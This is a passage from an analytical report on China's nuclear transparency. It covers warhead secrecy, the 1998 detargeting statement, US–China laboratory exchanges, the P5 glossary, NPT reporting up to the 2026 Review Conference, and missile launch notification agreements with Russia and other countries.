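Wu thinks China withholds more information than deterrence requires. He would keep secret the exact number of weapons, where China stores and deploys them, the precise range and accuracy of its missiles, and their trajectories and guidance systems. But he sees no harm in disclosing the rough size of the arsenal, and he thinks naming missiles under development and announcing their flight tests would strengthen deterrence. He proposed a white paper with an upper limit on the stockpile, such as 300 or 500 warheads. Zhang had similarly suggested that China promise not to build beyond a stated level while the United States and Russia reduced their arsenals.

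Officials did not take up these ideas. In 2020 Fu Cong, the foreign ministry's arms control chief, was still defending "a certain degree of ambiguity in terms of its numbers", as the South China Morning Post reported.

Some of the secrecy seems to come from habit. No map showed the headquarters of China's missile force, although the American defence secretary Donald Rumsfeld had visited it in 2005 and other senior Americans followed. Wu blames overly broad classification and the lack of a procedure for releasing old secrets. Information also leaks without earning the government credit for openness. In 2014 an environmental monitoring centre in Shaanxi province mentioned work on the DF-41 intercontinental missile in a routine progress report on its website, which soon became inaccessible.

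### Unverifiable pledges and worst-case estimates

Critics object that nobody can check an intention. The usual Chinese answer is that China's conduct has matched its words. It has repeated the no-first-use pledge since 1964, it conducted fewer nuclear tests than the United States or the Soviet Union, and Fan notes that it was believed to store its warheads apart from its missiles. This evidence is relevant because a country planning a surprise attack would have reason to keep more weapons ready. But to make its pledge believable, China is relying mostly on facts about its capabilities, the kind it declines to declare. Foreigners know about the stored warheads largely through their own intelligence and research.

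The other common objection is that secrecy invites people to assume the worst. The American Nuclear Posture Review of April 2010 used the word "transparency" 17 times, often about China, according to Watching America's *Transparency Conceals Fear* (2010). The review expressed concern that China was expanding and improving its arsenal, though it acknowledged that this arsenal was much smaller than the American one. Soon afterwards, a team at Georgetown University suggested that China might have 3,000 warheads, and Victor Yesin, a retired Russian general, estimated 1,600 to 1,800. The Hiroshima Report, which Fan cites, put the figure at about 240.

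Fan dismissed the high numbers as "guesswork" that no serious official believed. Wu offered a better argument. A warhead needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and outside estimates of how much China had produced allowed for only a few hundred weapons, which was a good reason to reject 3,000. But China had never declared its stock of either material, so this ceiling also rested on foreign estimates. It did not cover future production, which Kristensen and colleagues list among the unknowns behind today's projections, along with the number of silos China will fill and the warheads each missile will carry.

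Wu recognises that high estimates can hurt China, since some foreigners used them to argue against cutting their own countries' arsenals. Other Chinese scholars doubt that disclosure would help. One of them, Guo Rui, found that Western media gave China little credit as it became more open about defence, and that their coverage varied with their home countries' relations with China. This suggests that publishing numbers would not win over hostile newspapers, but a credible figure might have spared military planners from preparing for 3,000 warheads.

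Fan also asked why China had kept its arsenal small once it could afford a larger one, a question that the later build-up reopened.

### The detargeting statement of 1998

The United States sometimes sought declarations of intent too. In 1997 it tried to persuade China to agree that neither country would aim its nuclear missiles at the other. The attempt failed because China wanted a mutual no-first-use pledge as part of the deal, according to a press report reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists (1998).

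China dropped this condition the following year. On 27 June 1998, in Beijing, Presidents Clinton and Jiang announced that their countries "will not target strategic nuclear weapons under their respective control at each other", in the words of the White House's *Achievements of U.S.-China Summit* (1998). Jiang told reporters that this made the two countries "partners, not adversaries", according to CBS News' *Highlights Of U.S.-China Summit*. Clinton claimed that the pledge would eliminate the danger of an accidental launch. Diamond's *Sino-U.S. Summit Yields Modest Advances in Arms Control Agenda* reports that Clinton also confirmed that the United States had not changed its position on first use.

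Washington and Moscow had made a similar arrangement in 1994. The Federation of American Scientists says that under it, most types of American long-range missile carried no target data. The older Minuteman III's computer needed some setting, so crews aimed the missile at the open ocean. A missile launched by mistake would be less likely to hit a city. But critics pointed out that crews could restore the old targets within minutes and that the other side had no way to check.

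Ten days after the Beijing announcement, the Pentagon acknowledged at a briefing that the two governments had not yet worked out any details, according to a summary in the Federation of American Scientists' *Mutual Detargeting News*. The Pentagon also said that American missiles had not been aimed at any country since 1994. The United States therefore did nothing new, and outsiders could not tell whether China did. If Chinese crews stored warheads separately and needed hours to fuel their missiles, an accidental launch was already unlikely. Washington had spent more than a year pursuing the statement, although it had the same weakness that Americans saw in the no-first-use pledge.

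### Visits between weapons laboratories

American and Chinese scientists learned far more from one another than their presidents disclosed. Siegfried Hecker directed Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first American bomb, from 1986 to 1997. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, Hecker (2026) describes how the contacts grew out of friendships among physicists. Yang Fujia of Fudan University in Shanghai toured Los Alamos in 1978. In 1982 he arranged for Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, to visit the test site at Lop Nur.

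Agnew walked through the tunnels and took home pieces of rock so that Los Alamos could study how explosions there shook the ground. His hosts asked for American help with electronic locks that prevent unauthorised detonation. The US Department of Energy refused, citing the NPT.

In June 1990 John Hopkins, who led the Los Alamos weapons programme, visited Lop Nur and several sites of the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's warheads. Three of the five people in his party had ties to American intelligence. According to Wu, China knew such visitors would collect intelligence but let them in because the two countries trusted each other.

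Trust between governments cannot be the whole explanation, because the Hopkins visit took place only a year after the Tiananmen crackdown, when relations were poor. Hecker believes that the Chinese scientists wanted to learn from the world's leading laboratories, and their requests for technology and joint research fit that motive. They also had some independence. In 1994 Yang advised Hecker to come as a scientist, because the academy could deal directly with a scientist, but an official would have to go through the defence science commission in Beijing.

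Hecker took his advice and spent part of October 1994 at the academy's centre in Mianyang. He and his colleagues got a sense of how the Chinese thought about safety and about maintaining weapons without tests. Their hosts were candid about their science but did not mention that the academy was exploding a device at Lop Nur that same week, and Hecker did not know about it at the time.

Reciprocity was also limited. Chinese weapons officials and scientists visited Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, the three American weapons laboratories, in February 1994. They asked to see the Nevada test site in return for the American visit to Lop Nur, but the Energy Department refused.

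The exchanges became a formal programme after the State Department asked the Energy Department in July 1994 to establish contacts, according to *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (Prindle 1998). Joint projects began in 1997 and covered protecting and accounting for nuclear material, technology for verifying treaties, export controls, and energy and the environment. None of these topics involved exchanging figures on either country's arsenal. In June 1998, the month of the detargeting statement, specialists spent a week at a civilian institute in Beijing, rather than a weapons plant, demonstrating a complete system for guarding and tracking nuclear material.

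### The Cox report and the failure to resume

The programme stopped in 1999 after a congressional committee under Christopher Cox accused China of stealing designs for advanced American warheads. China called the charge groundless. A panel under Admiral David Jeremiah, which reported to the director of central intelligence that April, was more cautious. It found that China had obtained classified warhead information by espionage, including basic design information on the W88, a modern submarine missile warhead. But it thought China had more likely used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American ones. The panel also wanted the government to weigh the benefits of laboratory contacts before giving them up.

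The Cox report blurred the distinction between espionage and the official exchanges. *Cox report and the US-China arms control technical exchange program* disputes the report's suggestion that weapons scientists had met without proper controls. Hecker writes that officials from six government bodies supervised the programme so closely that Los Alamos lost its ties with the Chinese weapons designers. He had an interest in defending his laboratory, but his evidence is persuasive because he is complaining about the supervision.

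China cut off contact with the American laboratories for several years. In January 2004 Hu Side, a former head of the weapons academy, told Hecker that he wanted to resume contact. General Qian Shaojun, who oversaw the Chinese weapons programme, would agree only if a senior American official stated in writing that the earlier cooperation had been legal and had benefited both sides.

Linton Brooks, who ran the American weapons complex, could get the Bush administration to agree to the word "legal" but not to "mutually beneficial". The Obama administration did not provide the statement either. Qian's insistence was partly personal, because many Chinese people had believed the Cox report and concluded that their famous weapons scientists were thieves. The dispute kept the two countries' weapons laboratories apart, even though neither side had to reveal a secret to settle it.

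Civilian work recovered more easily. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, American laboratories helped improve security at 11 facilities that held radioactive material. *Technical cooperation on nuclear security between the United States and China* (2011) describes similar projects under an agreement on peaceful uses of nuclear technology. But Hu told Hecker that only about 100 of the academy's 20,000 employees worked on nuclear material accounting and related subjects. Cooperation in that field gave Americans little contact with the people who designed and maintained the weapons.

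The academy's experts met unofficially with American scholars, including John Lewis of Stanford University and a committee of the US National Academies. These meetings continued after the Cox report because they did not involve the government laboratories. They helped each side learn how the other reasoned, although Li (2015), in *Chinese Thinking On Nuclear Weapons*, found them "sometimes difficult and inefficient", partly because the two sides used the same terms differently. Americans often asked about the logic of China's nuclear development and the ultimate goal of its modernisation, and Wu reports that the Chinese participants often had no answer that fitted the question.

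## Talks among the five nuclear powers, the shared glossary and NPT reports, from 2009

In February 2008, while the American and Chinese weapons laboratories were still out of contact, the British defence secretary, Des Browne, offered to bring together the laboratories of all five nuclear-weapon states for a technical conference on how to verify that a state had dismantled its warheads. The first conference met in London in September 2009. *Overcoming disunity* (Hoell and Persbo, 2020), a study based on interviews with more than 60 officials and experts, reports that by then the agenda had widened to confidence-building in general and most of the participants were policy officials. The talks became known as the P5 process because the five nuclear-weapon states are also the five permanent members of the UN Security Council.

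The wider agenda probably made the talks easier for China, because diplomats could discuss trust without asking what foreigners could see and measure. Specialists discussing how to check a dismantled warhead would soon have had to address that question.

### How the talks work

Since 2011 the members have taken turns as coordinator. The coordinator hosts a conference, usually once a year, and organises smaller meetings of ambassadors and experts in between. Officials have resisted fixed procedures so that they can adapt the talks quickly.

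France and Russia were next in line to host in 2017 and 2018, but relations among the five had become so poor that neither held a formal conference. China took over in July 2018 and hosted one in Beijing on 30 January 2019. China's State Council Information Office claims that this restarted a deadlocked process. That is fair for the formal conferences, though senior officials had still met in Geneva in April 2018.

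In Beijing the five adopted their first formal work plan, which had five subjects:

- a glossary of nuclear terms, led by China;
- nuclear doctrines, led by Britain;
- a treaty to end the production of plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons, led by France;
- peaceful uses of nuclear energy, discussed in Vienna;
- a protocol in which the five would promise not to use nuclear weapons in South-East Asia's nuclear-weapon-free zone, led by China.

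No member had to declare its weapons for any of these. The doctrine talks suited China's view that openness about intentions matters most. The governments sent each other their doctrines before a meeting in New York in October 2019, where they made short statements and asked each other questions. Officials from all five told Hoell and Persbo that these talks were immensely valuable, but at the London conference of February 2020 they declined to give an example of a misunderstanding the talks had cleared up.

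China was less comfortable discussing the production of material for nuclear weapons. It is the only one of the five that has not announced a halt to production, and Western officials asked why it would not do so if it did not intend to enlarge its arsenal drastically. France hosted two expert meetings on the proposed treaty to ban this production, in September 2019 and January 2020, but formal negotiations did not begin.

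### Why China prefers five countries to three

In a January 2022 interview with the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (*Transcript*), Fu Cong, then the Chinese foreign ministry's arms control chief, called the American proposal for talks with China and Russia "a ruse or hoax" to cover Washington's own inaction. He asked whether the United States wanted China to build up to the American level or planned to come down to China's, and claimed that American officials could not answer. But he said that China and the United States dealt with each other "quite professionally" within the P5.

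Three-way talks on limits would have to start with how many weapons each country has, whereas the P5 has discussed policies and vocabulary. The P5 also adopts documents by consensus, so China can block a text it dislikes. Britain and France have smaller arsenals than China, which makes it harder to treat China as the only missing party to a deal between the largest nuclear powers. None of the other four has made an unconditional no-first-use pledge, so China can present its own policy as the most restrained.

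Of these advantages, Fu cited only the gap in numbers and the no-first-use pledge as reasons. The others are inferred from how the talks work. He also said that China was open to a two-way dialogue with Washington under the right conditions. At Shenzhen in November 2026, China did accept a three-way dialogue, but its subject was reducing nuclear risks.

### The leaders' statement of January 2022

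On 3 January 2022 the leaders of the five countries declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", a sentence Reagan and Gorbachev had used in 1985. According to Fu, this was the first joint statement on nuclear weapons by the leaders of all five.

Fu said it took two years of work. China proposed that the P5 reaffirm the sentence together, but the Trump administration was not interested. Russia supported the idea, the Biden administration agreed to it, and Britain and France agreed last. Fu had an obvious interest in giving China the credit, but he also pointed out that China had already put the sentence in its national report to the NPT and in a declaration with Russia, both of which other governments could check.

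The leaders also reaffirmed that they were not aiming nuclear weapons at each other or at any other state. Fu called this a concrete measure against accidental launch, but outsiders cannot verify it, just as they could not verify the US–Chinese statement of 1998.

China coordinated the P5 again from August 2024 to August 2025. Its white paper of November 2025 describes this as a year of work on mutual trust and communication about nuclear policies. The same passage lists the Beijing conference, the leaders' statement and the glossary as earlier achievements but names no conference or document from the latest term, which suggests that the five agreed on little they could publish.

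### What is in the glossary

American and Chinese scientists published a glossary of about 1,000 nuclear security terms in 2008. The US National Academies, which took part, describe the P5 glossary as a result of that work. The five governments approved their own project in 2009 and in 2011 set up a working group led by China.

The P5 (2015) published the first edition of the glossary in April of that year, with 227 terms in English, Chinese, French and Russian. The second edition (P5, 2022) adds 60 terms and does not reprint the old ones, so the two volumes together define 287. China submitted the second edition to the NPT's members on behalf of all five states in a working paper (P5, 2021).

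Part of the work on the glossary was separating ideas that translation can confuse. The Chinese word *anquan* can mean safety or security. The glossary uses it for nuclear safety, which means preventing accidents, and uses *anbao* for nuclear security, which includes preventing theft. The 2022 edition often translates the English word "arrangement" into French as "legally non-binding arrangement", which makes explicit that it implies no legal duty.

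Many definitions are short and leave the difficult part to later negotiators:

| Term and edition | Agreed meaning, in brief | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear parity, 2015 | One country's nuclear forces are "perceived" as roughly equal to another's | Who judges, and how close the forces must be |
| Reciprocal visit, 2015 | States voluntarily let each other's officials into their facilities | How much visitors see, which the host decides |
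| De-target, 2022 | In peacetime, no missile is aimed at any state's territory | How anyone could check |
| Information exchange, 2022 | Two or more states agree to disclose information to each other | Which information, and whether anyone verifies it |
| On-site inspection, 2022 | Inspectors get access to another party's "specified" facilities under an agreement | Whether they can visit a site the host has not declared |

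In the 2015 glossary, the five powers defined transparency as a state's "voluntary disclosure of information relating to its national security policies", on the principle of undiminished security for all. This is close to China's own doctrine, and a compulsory exchange of missile data under New START would hardly fit the definition. The 2022 edition defines a "transparency measure" more broadly, as a "voluntary or agreed" rule or measure for providing information on plans, activities or capabilities, and a treaty's data exchange fits that definition well. China coordinated the work on both editions and accepted both definitions, but the foreword to each states that the glossary has no legal status and commits no government to any position.

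The 2022 edition also adds a chapter of 12 terms on verification, monitoring and inspection. One of them, "information barrier", means equipment or procedures that protect secrets while allowing the measurement an inspection needs. For example, a detector might show inspectors that a container holds plutonium without displaying the full radiation reading, which could reveal details of a warhead's design. Negotiators could use this definition with little change.

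Most of the omissions are strategic terms. The first edition lists only "nuclear parity" under strategic policy. The second adds "de-target", "nuclear declaratory policy" and "positive security assurances", which are promises to help a state that suffers or faces a nuclear attack. Neither edition defines deterrence, strategic stability, first strike or no first use under that heading, although the five states disagree more about these ideas than about reactor types.

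"Deployed" has no entry in either edition's chapter on nuclear arms, although the 2015 definition of arms reduction refers to "deployed and/or non-deployed" warheads. The distinction would matter to China. If it stored 100 warheads a few kilometres from their missiles, a treaty that counted only warheads mounted on missiles would count none of them, while one that counted warheads available within a day might count them all.

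### Whether shared vocabulary has to come first

P5 officials told Hoell and Persbo that the idea for the glossary came from treaty negotiations between the United States and the Soviet Union, where the two sides could interpret the same term differently. They called the glossary "nuts and bolts technical work". Governments must agree on what a launcher is before they can count launchers against a limit. Unofficial talks between Chinese and American specialists had also run into differing interpretations of terms.

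Critics objected that the first edition borrowed many definitions from existing glossaries, including those of the IAEA and the test ban treaty, and lacked disarmament vocabulary. One told Hoell and Persbo that the project was "adding insult to injury" for countries without nuclear weapons, when the five were questioning their earlier disarmament commitments. Officials answered that the five had reaffirmed earlier work by adopting existing definitions, and borrowing a definition does not make it less useful. The second edition still takes many definitions from IAEA publications.

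The critics are more persuasive about priorities. Negotiators need shared terms, but they can agree on them while drafting a treaty, as the United States and Russia did for New START. The five produced two editions of the glossary in about a decade without defining the strategic terms that divide them most. A shared definition also doesn't settle a dispute about facts. The 2015 edition defines a "decoupled" underground explosion, the kind the United States later accused China of carrying out at Lop Nur, and the two governments still disagree about whether there was one. The glossary shows that the five can cooperate on a text for years, but it is weak evidence that they must agree on vocabulary before negotiations. That claim matters for later proposals to agree on a shared AI vocabulary.

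### The reports promised in 2010

The five presented both editions of the glossary as a step towards the transparency they had promised at the 2010 NPT Review Conference. Members normally hold these conferences every five years to assess how they are carrying out the treaty. In its action plan, the 2010 conference also encouraged the five to agree on a standard form for reporting on disarmament.

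Perfilyev writes in *Transparency with Chinese Characteristics* (2011) that experts generally expected such reports to cover arsenals and stocks of weapons material. China insisted at the conference that reporting must not harm national security. It also blocked wording on a global halt to the production of weapons material and opposed any language that required reductions or objected to the growth of arsenals.

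By its own count, China had submitted six national reports by November 2025. The foreign ministry's *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, published in 2026, appears to be the seventh. It describes policy, alert levels and civil safeguards, but China still does not declare its stockpile.

The United States and Britain have disclosed much more, although not always in their NPT reports. The table below compares the three governments' disclosures from all official sources. Its stockpile figures come from *Transparency and Accountability at the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (Hartwell and Spilman, 2026).

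| Item | China | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockpile | Never declared | 5,113 warheads in September 2009; 3,750 in September 2020; another declaration in 2024 | No more than 225 warheads, fewer than 160 of them operationally available (2010) |
| Delivery vehicles | Displays types at parades, gives no totals | Declared totals under New START, such as 812 deployed missiles and bombers in March 2012 | Has published figures for its submarine missiles |
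| Fissile material | No declared halt to production for weapons; last civil plutonium figure is for 2016 | Declared halt; civil plutonium figures, recently late | Declared halt; civil plutonium figures, recently late |
| Doctrine | Unconditional no first use; "moderate" alert in peacetime | Published posture reviews; no pledge against first use | Published defence reviews; no unconditional pledge against first use |

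China makes the clearest promise of the three about when it would use nuclear weapons, but it discloses far less than the United States and Britain about how many it has. Hartwell and Spilman note that the American and British figures also have limits, because outsiders often cannot verify voluntary disclosures and governments can reverse the practice. Britain partly reversed its own in 2021.

When the United States disclosed its total in 2010, it also released yearly figures going back to 1962. Hartwell and Spilman cite the view that historical information is an easier first step towards openness. China could start by disclosing the size of its 1980s arsenal, which would be of little help to someone planning an attack today but would give outsiders an official figure to check their old estimates against.

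### The 2026 Review Conference

Countries without nuclear weapons had wanted stronger reporting for years. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs has published proposed conference wording that calls for "robust reporting", on the grounds that the treaty has no specific mechanism for holding states to their disarmament duties. A preparatory meeting in 2025 failed to strengthen the treaty's review process after disagreement involving nuclear-armed states, including China, emerged on the last day, according to the Arms Control Association's *Divisions Among Nuclear States Mar NPT Meeting*.

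The Review Conference opened in New York on 27 April 2026. The five nuclear-weapon states forced the removal of passages that would have committed them to begin disarmament negotiations, or even to pursue discussions urgently. They also removed milder requests that they be more transparent and accountable, as Chatham House reports in *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026). The final draft only called on them to hold "constructive dialogue".

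The conference failed to agree even on that draft. Its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, put forward four versions, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference*. On 22 May he announced that consensus was impossible, Flatoff and Kimball report in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*. The United States and Iran were apparently the immediate obstacle, because they disagreed over references to Iran's nuclear programme, according to the Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026). It was the first time that three Review Conferences in a row had failed, Elbahtimy notes in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*. But agreement on the final draft would have done little for reporting, because the five had already removed the requests for transparency.

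The American delegation used the conference to draw attention to China's build-up. It said it had proposed multilateral talks on "transparency, risk reduction, and nuclear testing", according to the Arms Control Association's *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*. Published accounts attribute the deletions to the five as a group, so it is unclear which passages China opposed, though the deletions are consistent with its objections in 2010. The United States also helped to remove a request that all five be more transparent, even though it was asking for talks on transparency.

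## Missile launch notifications, from 2009

China leaves weapon numbers out of its NPT reports, but since 2009 it has had an agreement to tell Russia before it launches certain missiles. The agreement is meant to reduce the risk that one country will mistake another's missile test for an attack. A radar crew can track a rising missile but cannot see whether it carries a nuclear warhead or a dummy, and the government has only minutes to decide how to respond. *Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026), a study of launch notices for the research institute Pacific Forum, describes how Russian officers in 1995 mistook a Norwegian research rocket for an American submarine-launched missile attack.

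Advance notice lets a Russian radar crew check what it sees against what China announced. Suppose China has told Russia that it will fire one missile on Tuesday from a base in Shanxi into China's western desert. If the crew sees one missile on that path on Tuesday, it is very probably the test. Four missiles, or one heading for Siberia, would not match the notice. An attacker could announce a test as cover for a real strike, so a notice reduces the risk of a mistake but does not prove that a launch is harmless.

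### The agreement with Russia

Russia wanted the agreement because China fires most of its intercontinental missile tests north or north-east, towards Russian territory. In April 2008 Vladimir Putin told President Bush that his foreign minister was working hard to conclude one. The two governments signed it in Beijing on 13 October 2009, and it took effect in December 2010. RFE/RL quoted Li Daguang, of China's National Defense University, as saying at the time that missile launches were "core state secrets rarely disclosed to other countries".

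The agreement covers launches of ballistic missiles with a range of more than 2,000 kilometres, but only those roughly towards the other country. China must announce launches to the west, north-west, north and north-east, and Russia those to the east, north-east, south and south-east. Both must also give notice of every space launch, whatever its direction, because a space rocket can look like a missile on radar. The definition requires a missile to follow a ballistic path for most of its flight, which excludes cruise missiles and might exclude some weapons that glide for long distances.

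Suppose China plans to fire a DF-26 westwards on 10 June. It must notify Russia between 11 May and 9 June, because a notice is due at most 30 days and at least 24 hours before the launch. China gives the category of missile, the launch area, the date and time, and the area where it expects the warhead to land. If the launch is delayed, the notice remains valid for 14 days. China must confirm the launch within 48 hours of firing the missile.

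China can send a single notice for a group of missiles launched within an hour of each other. This provision could matter for tests like one in December 2024, when it fired several intercontinental missiles in quick succession from a training base in western China. Without a notice, several missiles rising together would look much more like an attack than a single missile would.

Either side could also withhold advance notice of launches in exceptional cases during the first five years, and since then each has been able to do so for up to two missile launches a year. Russia therefore cannot assume that an unannounced Chinese launch breaks the agreement.

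The notices are confidential, so outsiders cannot check whether the two sides comply. They presumably pass between the defence ministries, which have had a direct line since 2008. Officials from the two ministries meet at least once a year to discuss the agreement. According to the Chinese government, the defence ministers, Wei Fenghe and Sergei Shoigu, signed an extension to December 2030 by video conference on 15 December 2020, one day before the agreement was due to expire.

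Over the years Russia can build a record of how often China tests missiles and roughly where, but the 2009 agreement, unlike the 1997 border agreement, gives Russia no right to inspect.

### How it compares with other arrangements

The United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar duty in 1971, to notify each other of missile launches that would leave their own territory in the other's direction. In 1988 they extended it to every launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile. That agreement, *Notifications of Launches of Intercontinental Ballistic Missiles and Submarine-launched Ballistic Missiles* (1988), has six short articles. The Hague Code of Conduct, a voluntary code against the spread of ballistic missiles, dates from 2002 and has 145 participating countries.

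| | China–Russia, 2009 | US–Soviet, 1988 | Hague Code, 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missiles covered | Ballistic, range above 2,000 km | Intercontinental and submarine-launched | Ballistic |
| Direction of flight | Towards the other country | Any | Any |
| Space launches | All | Not covered | All |
| Timing of notice | 24 hours to 30 days before | At least 24 hours before | Before launch, no fixed minimum |
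| Notice valid for | 14 days | 4 days | The launch window it gives |
| Contents for a missile | Category, launch area, date, time, impact area | Date, launch area, impact area | General class, launch window, launch area, direction |
| Report after launch | Within 48 hours | None | Yearly totals |
| Permitted exceptions | Two missile launches a year | None | None stated |
| Channel | Presumably defence ministries | Nuclear Risk Reduction Centres | Exchange among participants |
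| Confidentiality | Notices confidential | No clause in the text | Confidential among participants |
| Legal force and duration | Binding, until December 2030 | Binding, no end date, 12 months' notice to leave | Voluntary |

China's 2009 agreement with Russia requires more in several respects than the 1988 agreement between Moscow and Washington. China must notify Russia if it fires a DF-26 towards Russia, although the DF-26 is not an intercontinental missile, and it must report after a launch as well as before it. But the 2009 agreement also leaves larger gaps, because it covers only launches in certain directions and allows exceptions.

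The limit on direction also makes less sense now. In 2021 China tested a system that puts a weapon into partial orbit. Such a weapon could reach Russia even if China launched it in the opposite direction. Alberque and colleagues conclude from this test, and from the growing range of both countries' missiles, that the idea of a "directional" test is increasingly irrelevant.

The 1988 agreement has lasted well. The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centres in Washington and Moscow, staffed by translators and experts, exchange the notices. Russia says it kept sending them after it stopped carrying out New START in 2023, and neither government has accused the other of violating the 1988 agreement. In 2000 the two governments also agreed to set up a joint centre in Moscow to share early-warning data, but disputes over missile defence, funding and liability kept it from opening.

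China has not joined the Hague Code. Chinese officials have argued that the established missile powers wrote it and that it neglects developing countries that want to launch satellites. They would rather discuss the subject at the United Nations. Their complaint about who wrote the code is fair, since the first draft came from a group of states that restrict missile exports. But the code does not forbid satellite launches, and China already gives the UN a list of its space launches, though only every two years and after they have taken place.

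### Two tests in the Pacific

On 25 September 2024 China fired a DF-31B, a land-based intercontinental missile, from Hainan into the Pacific near French Polynesia. It carried a dummy warhead more than 11,000 kilometres. China had not tested an intercontinental missile over the open ocean since 1980. Only the later test, in July 2026, was a submarine launch, although ECFR describes both tests that way.

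China's defence ministry called the 2024 launch a normal part of annual training that was not aimed at any country. The state news agency, Xinhua, added that Beijing had "informed concerned countries in advance" (Brovko, *China reported for the first time on the test*). According to Alberque and colleagues, the United States, Australia, France, Japan and New Zealand reportedly received notice. It is unclear how much notice they got. French Polynesia complained that nobody had told it, although France, which is responsible for its defence, had received notice.

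China had no duty to tell any of these countries. It probably had no duty to tell Russia either, because a missile flying from Hainan to French Polynesia heads slightly south of east, a direction the 2009 agreement does not cover.

In the second test, on 6 July 2026, a Chinese nuclear-powered submarine fired a missile with a dummy warhead at 12.01 p.m. Beijing time, hours after China had notified several Pacific countries, as ul Khaliq (2026) reports. Australia, New Zealand and Japan confirmed receiving notice. The United States also received notice, but the State Department complained that it came only a few hours before the test and gave too few details, according to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches*. The missile is believed to have landed near Tuvalu.

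China again called the test routine. The next day Chen Xi, a defence ministry spokesman, said the advance notice showed the openness and transparency of the Chinese armed forces, according to the Global Times article *China's advance notification of submarine missile launch test shows openness, transparency* (2026).

The governments that received notice were not reassured. Lendon, in *China conducts rare submarine-launched ballistic missile test, angering Pacific neighbors*, collected their reactions:

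- Australia's foreign minister, Penny Wong, called the test "destabilizing" and linked it to a rapid military build-up that lacked transparency.
- New Zealand's foreign minister, Winston Peters, called it "unwelcome and concerning" and said the missile had landed in the South Pacific nuclear-free zone.
- Japan expressed "serious concerns" about China's growing military activity and urged it to reconsider such tests.
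- The US State Department said it had monitored the launch, criticised China's "rapid and opaque" nuclear build-up and asked for arms control talks.

These were mostly objections to the test and the build-up, which a longer notice would not have answered. Lendon also notes that such tests are routine for nuclear powers. The US Navy had fired four submarine-launched missiles off Florida the previous September. China had promised under the nuclear-free zone's protocols not to test nuclear explosives there or threaten its members with nuclear weapons. The missile carried a dummy warhead, so its flight was not a test of a nuclear explosive.

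The United States complained more specifically about the notices' timing and detail. A few hours' notice is enough to warn a radar crew if the message reaches it promptly, but it leaves little time to ask questions or correct a mistake. If the notice omits the launch area or the expected impact area, the crew has less information to compare with what it sees on radar.

On 11 August 2026, at the Conference on Disarmament, the United States and 40 other countries called for at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile and space launches. Each notice would include the general class of missile, the launch window and the launch area. The countries did not name China but complained that "recent missile testing activity in the Pacific area" had not followed standard practice, according to the Finnish Foreign Ministry's *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (2026).

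Beijing called the appeal "politically motivated" and told the countries to stop abusing multilateral arms control bodies, according to OODA Loop's *After China's missile test, US and allies demand 24-hour warning next time*. China is already bound to give Russia 24 hours' notice of the launches their agreement covers.

### Why China has no agreement with the United States

The August appeal followed years of American attempts to agree with China on ways to prevent military accidents. The United States proposed rules for encounters at sea and in the air, modelled on its 1972 agreement with the Soviet Union, but China objected that such an agreement implied hostility. In 2014 the two defence ministries signed a memorandum on notifying each other of major military activities. It is non-binding and does not require either side to announce any specific activity.

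China has avoided negotiating a launch notification agreement with the United States. In the P5 process, it has not opposed discussing launch notices in principle but has generally avoided binding commitments. Chinese participants in unofficial talks have argued that notices should be part of a wider arms control arrangement that also addresses the imbalance between the arsenals. This would make a simple safety measure depend on a much harder negotiation.

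Alberque and colleagues suggest several other reasons. One possibility they raise is that a day's notice would let American intelligence have aircraft and sensors ready to record a missile's performance. China already publishes warnings to ships and aircraft before many of its tests, but these mark a danger area and don't identify a missile as the cause, so a formal notice would still provide more information.

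They also point out that China does not normally test missiles towards the east and that American tests in the Pacific do not threaten Chinese territory, so neither country had Russia's reason to negotiate. Geography probably explains much of the difference before 2024, but this explanation is less persuasive now that China has fired two missiles into the Pacific.

China may also have feared criticism of how often it tests. In 2021 it launched more ballistic missiles in tests than the rest of the world combined. But American sensors can count many of these launches anyway, and an agreement could keep the notices confidential, as the one with Russia does.

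The paper's remaining explanation is that Chinese planners may fear American ships and aircraft will take more risks near China if accidents become less likely. This explains China's reluctance over rules at sea better than its reluctance over launch notifications, because a launch agreement would do little to make patrols in the South China Sea safer.

China's agreement with Russia shows that it can accept binding launch notices, so secrecy alone cannot explain its refusal to make the same commitment to the United States. More likely reasons are that the two countries have poor relations and that, until recently, China had not tested missiles in America's direction.

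### Voluntary notice and binding duty

Because notice was voluntary, China could give it in 2024 and 2026 without negotiating an agreement, and could include Australia and New Zealand, which a treaty with Washington would not have covered. China can also give voluntary notice without appearing to concede anything to the United States. ECFR takes the two notices as a sign that Beijing sees value in the practice.

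But China can also decide to give no notice next time, and other voluntary notices have lapsed. The Moscow Times' *US agrees to announce missile launches* reports that Russia began sending notices under the Hague Code in 2004 and stopped in 2008, complaining that the United States and others were not doing the same. The United States started sending its own in 2010, partly to persuade Russia to resume.

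A binding duty to notify would make an unannounced launch more informative. If China had to announce every launch towards the United States and normally did so, an unannounced missile would be a reason for immediate concern. When notice is voluntary, it may just be a test that China chose not to mention. But under a binding duty, a lost or late message could make a harmless launch look more threatening than it would have without any agreement. The agreement would therefore need a reliable channel for notifications and regular meetings where either side can raise complaints like the American one of July 2026.

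A legally binding agreement does not guarantee compliance. India and Pakistan have had one since 2005, and each complains that the other has failed to announce some launches. The US–Soviet agreement may have survived because both governments found it useful rather than because it was binding. Alberque and colleagues find that narrow agreements addressing a real security concern tend to last, while more ambitious ones often fail.

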